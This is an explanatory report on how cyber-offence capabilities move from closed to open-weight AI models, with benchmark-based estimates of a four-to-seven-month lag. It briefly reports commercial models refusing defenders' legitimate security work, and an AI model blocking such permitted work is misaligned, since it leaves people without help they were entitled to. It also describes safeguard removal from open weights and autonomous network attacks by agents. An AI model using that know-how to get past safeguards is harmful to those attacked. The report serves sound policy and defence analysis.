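# How fast misuse-relevant AI capabilities spread through open models and agent frameworks, and how safety practice keeps up

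## Open models, agents and the capabilities that matter for misuse

Open-weight AI models are published as files that anyone can download, run and change. Closed models stay on servers that the developer controls, and others use them remotely. The most capable models have mostly been closed, but open models with similar abilities follow within months. Some of these abilities, such as finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, can be used to do serious harm. Free agent software lets a downloaded model carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments, AI companies and security teams disagree about how much this matters and what developers should do before publishing a model.

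### Weights and what they allow

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to what a user types. Developers produce them through long and very expensive training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and the main GPT models private. Three Chinese companies, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, publish the weights of the GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models.

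People often call such models "open source", but the term usually overstates how much has been released. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody outside the company could rebuild the model from scratch. The omission hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model. Licence terms do not reliably prevent misuse either. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

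Open models also vary widely in size. Among the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Worries about misuse concern the few largest models.

A developer first trains a base model on a large body of text, then applies post-training, which shapes the model's skills and refusals. Post-training alone can change a model a great deal. On its model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain over the previous version, GLM-5.2, to post-training on the same base. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had the model attempt tasks in a large and varied set of simulated workspaces, used a separate grader agent to score the attempts, and rewarded success.

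Outsiders can do something similar on a smaller scale. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, often by someone other than its developer, and it costs a small fraction of the original training. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It doesn't require the other model's weights, so a closed model can serve as the source. A modified copy of a released model is called a derivative. Many derivatives are just compressed versions that store each weight less precisely ("quantization"), which shrinks the file but reduces quality somewhat.

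### What a developer gives up by publishing

In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, distinguishes two kinds of safeguard. Model-level safeguards are tendencies to refuse that are built into the model's weights. System-level safeguards, such as classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, run alongside the model on the server. A closed developer has both and can also monitor accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this layering "defence-in-depth", but sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

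The developer of a closed model can respond to a failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, lists the options in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer can detect and disrupt misuse, repair safeguards as weaknesses appear, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options for the copies other people hold. Those copies still have the refusals the model was trained to give, but someone with the weights can often remove them.

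On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its two strongest models (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*). Anthropic could not be sure of complying customer by customer, so it switched both models off for everyone (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Four days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. No order to Z.ai could have withdrawn the copies people then made. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were out (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

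### Why people want open weights

In the same shutdown, businesses that had built products on Fable 5 lost them overnight over a dispute they had no part in. With an open-weight model, no provider can change or retire the version a customer depends on. AISI counts this among the benefits of open release, along with privacy. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to an AI company. It can also fine-tune the model for its own work and pay only for the computing.

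Price matters even to people who never download a model. Chang, in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*, reports that a subscription plan offered GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium tiers. Some research, including safety research, is impossible without access to model weights. AISI says part of its own work on model transparency depends on them.

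Defenders have reason to want a model that no provider can restrict, because commercial models sometimes refuse to help them. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after leading US models declined to help. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, mentions a similar case, in which a commercial model refused to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in their own software.

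The economic value of all this is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI specifically, and reasoned by analogy from open-source software and open science. The analogy is plausible, but it does not quantify the benefit of any particular release.

### Agents, and the people behind them

A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model running in a loop. Someone sets a goal, and the model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The surrounding software, called the agent framework or harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. The framework supplies the loop, tools and memory, and sets what the agent can access. CAISI's tests, for example, include agents that work with email, calendars and documents. The loop can run for a long time. In one of Z.ai's coding tests, GLM-5.3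 had up to 600 turns and ten hours for each task.

Models and agent frameworks can largely be combined freely. Z.ai ran most of its tests of GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool for its closed models. An open model can therefore benefit from a framework that another company built.

A model usually passes through a chain of people between its training and its use on a real task, and GLM-5.3 passed through most of that chain within weeks. Its developer, Z.ai, trained it, chose the tests and wrote the licence. The model hub Hugging Face, which already held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, stores the files. Makers of derivatives started on the day the weights appeared, when a company named Unsloth published compressed versions. By early September, Hugging Face listed 37 quantized versions and three fine-tunes, and counted 410,074 downloads over the previous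 month.

Hosting companies run a model on their own servers and sell access to it, with whatever filters they choose to add, if any. KIberblick reports that Z.ai's licence requires these companies to pass a Z.ai safety review before using the model commercially, but only if their annual revenue exceeds $10 billion.

Framework maintainers write and update the agent software. One such framework, OpenCode, was among several coding platforms that offered early access to GLM-5.3 on the day it was announced, according to Yang (2026), *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, on the Chinese news site DoNews. Add-on authors write the plug-ins and connectors that extend a framework, for example by linking it to a database or a security scanner. The deployer assembles the parts, sets the agent's permissions and runs it.

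One organisation can hold several of these positions. Hugging Face was both hub and deployer when it investigated its breach. CAISI became a deployer when it tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. CAISI warns that its results might have differed on the official service, especially for safeguards. Anyone else who downloads the weights can also run them without Z.ai's service, and Z.ai cannot see what they do with them.

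### Flaws, exploits and dangerous biology

A misuse-relevant capability is one that materially helps someone cause serious harm. Repeating what any textbook contains does not qualify, because it adds little.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider make it do something it should not. If the software's developers don't know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. An exploit is working code that makes use of a flaw. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and a model can be much better at one than at the other.

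When developers learn of a software flaw, they publish a fix, or patch. The patch protects only the machines that install it, and many take days or months to do so. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The time between a fix becoming publicly visible and reaching users' machines is called the patch gap. An attacker who can quickly turn a patch into an exploit can use it during that gap.

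The benchmark ExploitBench measures how powerful an exploit a model can build from a known flaw. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. This ability is clearly relevant to misuse, but it also helps defenders learn which of their unpatched flaws an attacker could really use. Anthropic reported in May, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the slow part.

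One misuse-relevant capability in biology is helping someone with little laboratory training work out why a procedure with a dangerous pathogen keeps failing. Published tests of open models measure this less directly. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models CAISI tested. CAISI scored compliance and level of detail but not correctness, so the result is weak evidence about the model's ability, though good evidence about its refusals.

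### Three clocks

Arguments about how fast capabilities spread often confuse three dates: when a capability first exists, when anyone can download a model that has it, and when many people can use it. Four releases in 2026 show how far apart these dates can be.

| Model | Announcement or first access | Weights available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April, for selected partners | Not published |
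| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Mid-June, as a service | 16 June |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July, as a service | 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August, through coding tools | 28 August |

Even the date when a capability first existed is unclear. Anthropic and many of its partners had been using Mythos Preview to search for flaws for weeks before Anthropic announced it. Use then widened in stages without anyone downloading the model. About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic added roughly 150 more on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

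Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were both available as paid services before their developers published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 16 July as Kimi K3's release date, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) dates the publication of its weights to 27 July. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of security work, but subscribers to its coding plan could use the model on Z.ai's terms from the first day.

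Even after downloading an open model, a user needs enough hardware to run it. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes in full and 217 in its most compressed version, which loses a noticeable amount of quality. KIberblick estimates that a desktop Mac costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a moderately compressed version. It concludes that the release lowered the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggested, since anyone who could afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model.

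That is a fair point about cost, but a commercial provider can refuse a request or close an account, and KIberblick itself acknowledges that a private copy lacks this control. Not every user needs the hardware either, once a hosting company with lax rules has it. The date that matters for misuse is when many people can use a capability without its developer's safeguards. It comes some time after the weights are released, and compression and cheap hosting make it come sooner. The defender window is the time defenders have to prepare before that date.

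Release dates show the lag between open and closed models only if someone has tested both models on the same tasks and found them equally capable, so none of these intervals measures that lag. GLM-5.2 arrived ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not match it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

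## How far open models trail closed ones

To measure the lag, testers give open and closed models the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that did about as well as the open one, and subtract its release date from the open model's. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. If the two are equally good at cyber tasks, the open model trailed by 131 days.

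Published estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from three to ten months, mostly because different tests and rules match the same open model to different closed models.

### From test scores to months

Models rarely take exactly the same tests, so testers need a common scale. CAISI builds one with item response theory, a method that comes from grading exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

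pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. For its overall scale, CAISI used 35 models and 15 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). It set the scale so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about ten times in eleven.

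CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks, on which GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6. Overall, it was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, so its general lag was six months. A model's lag can therefore differ from one skill to another.

The formula gives each model only one ability, so a model that is good at spotting flaws but poor at exploiting them gets a score in between, which describes neither skill well.

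### General capability

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it used the index to estimate that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

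When Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026, the average lag was four months. Open models were 8 index points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was slightly longer than in the first estimate but well within that estimate's interval. The method had also changed, from averaging over score levels to averaging over days.

The four-month figure is a low estimate of the lag because Epoch uses a lenient test for catching up. Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the scores, and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. A model that is very probably a bit worse can pass that test. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

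The other reason is that Epoch AI counts back only to the last day on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, more than eight months earlier, but closed models stayed near that level until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November. On the central estimates, Epoch AI's method therefore gives Kimi K2.6 a lag of five months instead of eight. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which is another hint that an 8-point gap represents more than four months.

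Public benchmarks can give inflated scores because anyone can read the questions, which makes these tests easier to prepare for than private ones. A developer may train on the questions by accident because copies are all over the web (testers call this contamination). A developer may also keep adjusting a model until its score on that particular test goes up.

Researchers estimated that open models currently trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. They based this on about 110 measurements across nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, they set score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after a closed model an open model reached the same threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January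 2025, 4.3 months later.

Contamination may not fully explain why open models do worse on private tests. People who run these tests often reach Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, to keep their questions away from the developers, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Several of the benchmarks described as private are also only partly private. Still, Epoch AI accepts that open models tend to do worse on private tests and lists this among the reasons its estimate of the lag may be too short.

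CAISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which trailed GPT-5.5 by more on an unpublished benchmark than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real bug reports from 12 software projects, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On CAISI's unpublished PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line tools in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI's own software test put it well below the older Opus 4.6. PortBench is also harder, which leaves more room for strong models to pull ahead, so the larger gap doesn't measure contamination alone.

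### What AISI measured

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. It used two quite different methods to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the open models it thought most likely to lead.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, 25 call for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from 5 February, at all four levels of difficulty.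 DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four parts, with vulnerabilities that AISI's experts planted. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

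GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from late November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not sustain such a long plan. AISI also has far fewer of these simulated networks, which it calls ranges, than narrow tasks, so it treats the range results as weaker evidence.

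AISI's main estimate, based on these results together, is a lag of 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. Outsiders cannot check the older figure in detail, but AISI measured both, so the narrowing is more believable than if the figures had come from two different groups.

AISI also compared the costs of pairs of models at the developers' advertised prices, counting only the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so it may have paid different amounts.

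These prices make the lag slightly harder to interpret. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but someone on a fixed budget could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated runs make up for much of a model's unreliability if it succeeds occasionally, but they help much less if it always gets stuck at the same step.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

ExploitBench, the test built on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, gives partial credit, with up to 16 "flags" for each flaw. The easiest flags are for reaching the faulty code and making it crash, and the hardest is for running any code the attacker likes (arbitrary code execution). In its July assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 collected 21.4% of the flags, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI also set the models difficult capture-the-flag problems, which are security puzzles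 with a definite solution. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GPT-5.5 70.5%. Which closed model leads therefore depends on the test.

Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and was somewhat stronger. In a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

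Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20. This gap was sharper than the one in the averages. The assessment was preliminary and did not include an estimate of the lag in months. K3's overall cyber score was also less certain than the other models' scores because it was based only on ExploitBench.

GLM-5.3 closed much of that distance a few weeks later. Z.ai's own measurements, reported by KrASIA, put its ExploitBench score at 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's 17 September assessment ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, compared it directly with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench tasks (12%)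 and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance.

On this one test, the open model GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most striking cyber advance of the spring. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Both companies have reasons to overstate GLM-5.3's capabilities. Z.ai wants its model to look strong, and Anthropic, which restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, has some interest in making a rival's open release look dangerous. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body with no model to sell, provides a partial check. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This supports the reported size of the improvement over the predecessor, but not the claim that GLM-5.3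 nearly matches Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it still trailed the leading models. Z.ai likewise told KrASIA that GLM-5.3 is better at reviewing code and at finding and verifying flaws than at deep exploitation or complete operations.

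Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber capabilities, built from about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the group's findings, reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 ranked first among open models on this index, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. If that lag is counted back from the release of the weights, GLM-5.3 is level with the closed models of February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 can easily do worse on the index than on ExploitBench, because the index is a broad average and the near-tie on ExploitBench is only one of the results in it.

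### The estimates together

The table gives each estimate with its test. CAISI and Fasano and colleagues matched open models to closed ones without stating a lag in months, so the lag in those rows is the difference between the models' release dates.

| Test | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | Best available, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
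| Nine public benchmarks | Best available, 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | Best available, 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Overall scale (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Best available, September 2026 | About 7 |
| Internal cyber tests (AISI) | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| 70 narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4; 5 |
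| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Cyber scale (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| ExploitBench (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | Just under 5 |
| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

For cyber capabilities in 2026, every estimate of how far open models trail closed ones falls between four and seven months, which is decent agreement given how different the tests are. Averaging the estimates would be a mistake, though, because several share the same benchmarks and the differences between them have identifiable causes.

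### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag depends most on the choice of test, and a narrow enough test can show no lag at all. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 found software flaws about as well as Anthropic's Claude, and the headline called it a match for Mythos. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview collected more than two and a half times as many flags as GLM-5.2. Both results can be true because the first concerns finding flaws and the second concerns exploiting them. The open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. But both closed models beat it on ExploitBench.

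Benchmarks also become less useful once the best models score close to the maximum. They cannot register further improvement, so open models appear to catch up only because the leaders' scores have no room to rise. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on all three mathematics tests in CAISI's assessment, as did nearly every other model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it had no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure the model. ExploitBench and another difficult test, ExploitGym, appeared soon afterwards. Epoch AI found that the older tests had made GPT-5.5 look closer to Mythos Preview than it was, and that the newer ones showed the gap. A lag calculated from the older tests would have been too short for the same reason.

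ExploitBench is public, so Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 on its tasks, though nobody has shown that it did. Even without such training, rewarding a model for success in practice exercises will improve it most on tests that resemble those exercises. This may partly explain why GLM-5.3 does so well on ExploitBench and less well in Irregular's scenarios.

The testers also set different limits on how much a model could do in each attempt. CAISI stopped each ExploitBench attempt after 300 messages and limited the capture-the-flag problems to a million tokens, counting each input token as only a fraction of a token. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow tasks. A tight limit hurts only agents that are still making progress when they reach it. To check whether its limit had affected which closed models the open ones matched, AISI ran all 96 of its narrow tasks with 50 million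 tokens each. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models.

Elicitation, the work testers do to get the best performance out of a model, is harder to standardise, and small choices affect the scores. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 21.4% in CAISI's July assessment and 24% in the joint assessment with AISI. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An attacker who cared about one task would tune their set-up for it.

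CAISI and AISI tested the leading closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, because refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores. This is the right comparison for determining when a capability exists, but the public gets a version with the safeguards on, which may be less useful to a would-be attacker than an open model with a lower score.

Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a failure at any of them ends it. An agent that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will finish about half its attempts, while one that succeeds 95% of the time will finish fewer than one in five. Real agents can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others, so the arithmetic is only an illustration, but it helps explain how GLM-5.2 could be level with Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks and behind it on the simulated network.

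Finally, testers can only compare the models they have access to. Epoch AI needs enough public results to place a model on its index, and the leading companies do not always release their strongest systems. Some, like Mythos Preview, are used privately for weeks before they are announced. Any lag measured from a public date therefore understates how far open models trail the best existing closed model, by an amount only the companies know.

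### What a lag leaves out

All of these estimates measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have reached now. People often want to know how long the closed models' present lead will last. Past lags are an unreliable guide to that because they include only leads that have already ended, so a lead that lasts two years does not enter the data until it is over.

Cyber progress has been uneven. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In July, AISI warned that its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. But by October, open models had still not repeated the jump on complete attacks or on the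 broader index, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had moved the frontier again.

How soon someone can run an open model that matches the frontier also depends on their hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. That lag is considerably longer than the one for the largest open models of the same period. An attacker working from home may therefore have to wait longer than a well-funded group, which can run the largest models.

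A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous, because its targets don't get any safer when a closed company releases a better model. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind by Epoch's index, but *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that it could build working Firefox exploits for about $1,000 each. After Kimi K3's one complete run through "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They added that the simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built into the network.

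The evidence on misuse-relevant capabilities is also almost entirely about cyber. AISI says its results can't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities. Open models' lag in troubleshooting dangerous biology could be longer or shorter.

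## How a capability reaches open models and gets cheaper

Open models reach a given level of cyber capability about four to seven months after closed ones. Their developers can reach that level by inventing their own methods, copying other people's, giving an existing model more post-training, or training on a closed model's answers. Someone could also steal or leak a closed model's weights. Developers usually combine these routes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a particular model. Once the weights are public, nobody else has to pay for the training, and the cost of running a model with the same abilities keeps falling.

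### Working alone and copying methods

A developer that works independently needs researchers, data and above all computing power, or "compute". Most makers of open models have far less compute than the leading closed companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Having less compute pushes the smaller companies to use it efficiently, and DeepSeek has invented several techniques that save compute. But testing a new technique also takes compute, and richer companies can outbid the others for researchers. Epoch AI doubts that the smaller companies can invent better techniques than the leaders.

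Copying a capability is easier than developing it first, because researchers who know that something works know where to put their effort. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies had reasoning models, some trained with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months, although little about it was public.

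Open developers also publish their own methods. Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a faster way to do reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. One part of the system generates attempts and another updates the weights. If the two parts have to wait for each other, one slow attempt can leave expensive chips idle, which matters when tasks take hours. Z.ai separated them so that both could keep working. Anthropic and OpenAI can read the report too, so published methods speed up the leading developers as well.

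*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring cycle in which a closed company makes an advance, others work out how it did so, and the gap closes. On the paper's tests, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the current generation of agents. It concludes that the catch-up time halves with each cycle. However, that conclusion rests on only three cycles, and the testers still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 outscored it on the same tests.

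### More post-training on the same base

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after it published the weights of GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, so the difference between them shows how much post-training can add. Z.ai's model card gives these scores:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 24.4% | 54.4% |
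| ExploitGym, 2-hour limit | Writing exploits | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, 6-hour limit | Writing exploits | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Working through a command line | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | The same, with harder tasks | 4.6 | 28.3 |

GLM-5.2 was already good at finding flaws, which left GLM-5.3 little room to improve on CyberGym. GLM-5.3 gained more on harder tasks that GLM-5.2 had mostly failed, and its score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 was six times as high. It still trailed the best closed model in Z.ai's comparison, which solved 293 ExploitGym tasks in six hours.

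These are Z.ai's own results, and each CyberGym and ExploitGym score comes from a single run. ExploitGym's two-hour limit also favours fast models, which explains part of GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3. Z.ai assumed that GLM-5.3 produces 115 tokens a second and Kimi K3 only 40, so GLM-5.3 could produce nearly three times as many tokens in the same time.

This route needs a capable base model, enough compute to generate many attempts, and tasks that a computer can mark. Hacking suits it well because a computer can test whether an exploit works, and there are thousands of publicly known flaws to practise on. Biology suits it less because someone usually has to return to the laboratory to find out whether a suggestion would rescue a failed experiment. More post-training will therefore probably spread cyber skills faster than laboratory skills, although better general reasoning may help with both.

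Z.ai writes on the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. If so, training a model mainly to program better may also make it better at hacking. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Z.ai's researchers deliberately built hacking exercises from public vulnerability data before releasing GLM-5.3. Both accounts could be true, since a company can train for a skill and still be surprised by how quickly it improves.

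### Training on a closed model's answers

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that distillation originally required the probabilities the copied model, or "teacher", gives to each possible next word. Closed services don't reveal these, so what people now call distillation is closer to buying training examples.

Distillation doesn't take very many examples. Epoch AI notes that developers can distil DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens. It estimates that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill.

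Distillation has a known weakness on long tasks. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a student model that imitates a teacher trained by reinforcement learning tends to get much worse as the task gets longer. The student's training examples cover only situations the teacher got into. When the student makes a mistake the teacher would have avoided, it has no example to follow and is likely to make another. With reinforcement learning, a model can practise recovering from its own mistakes, but it has to generate those attempts itself, so a company cannot buy them from a competitor.

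A developer can still use a rival's closed model to write reinforcement learning tasks or grade attempts at them. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai used Claude for both.

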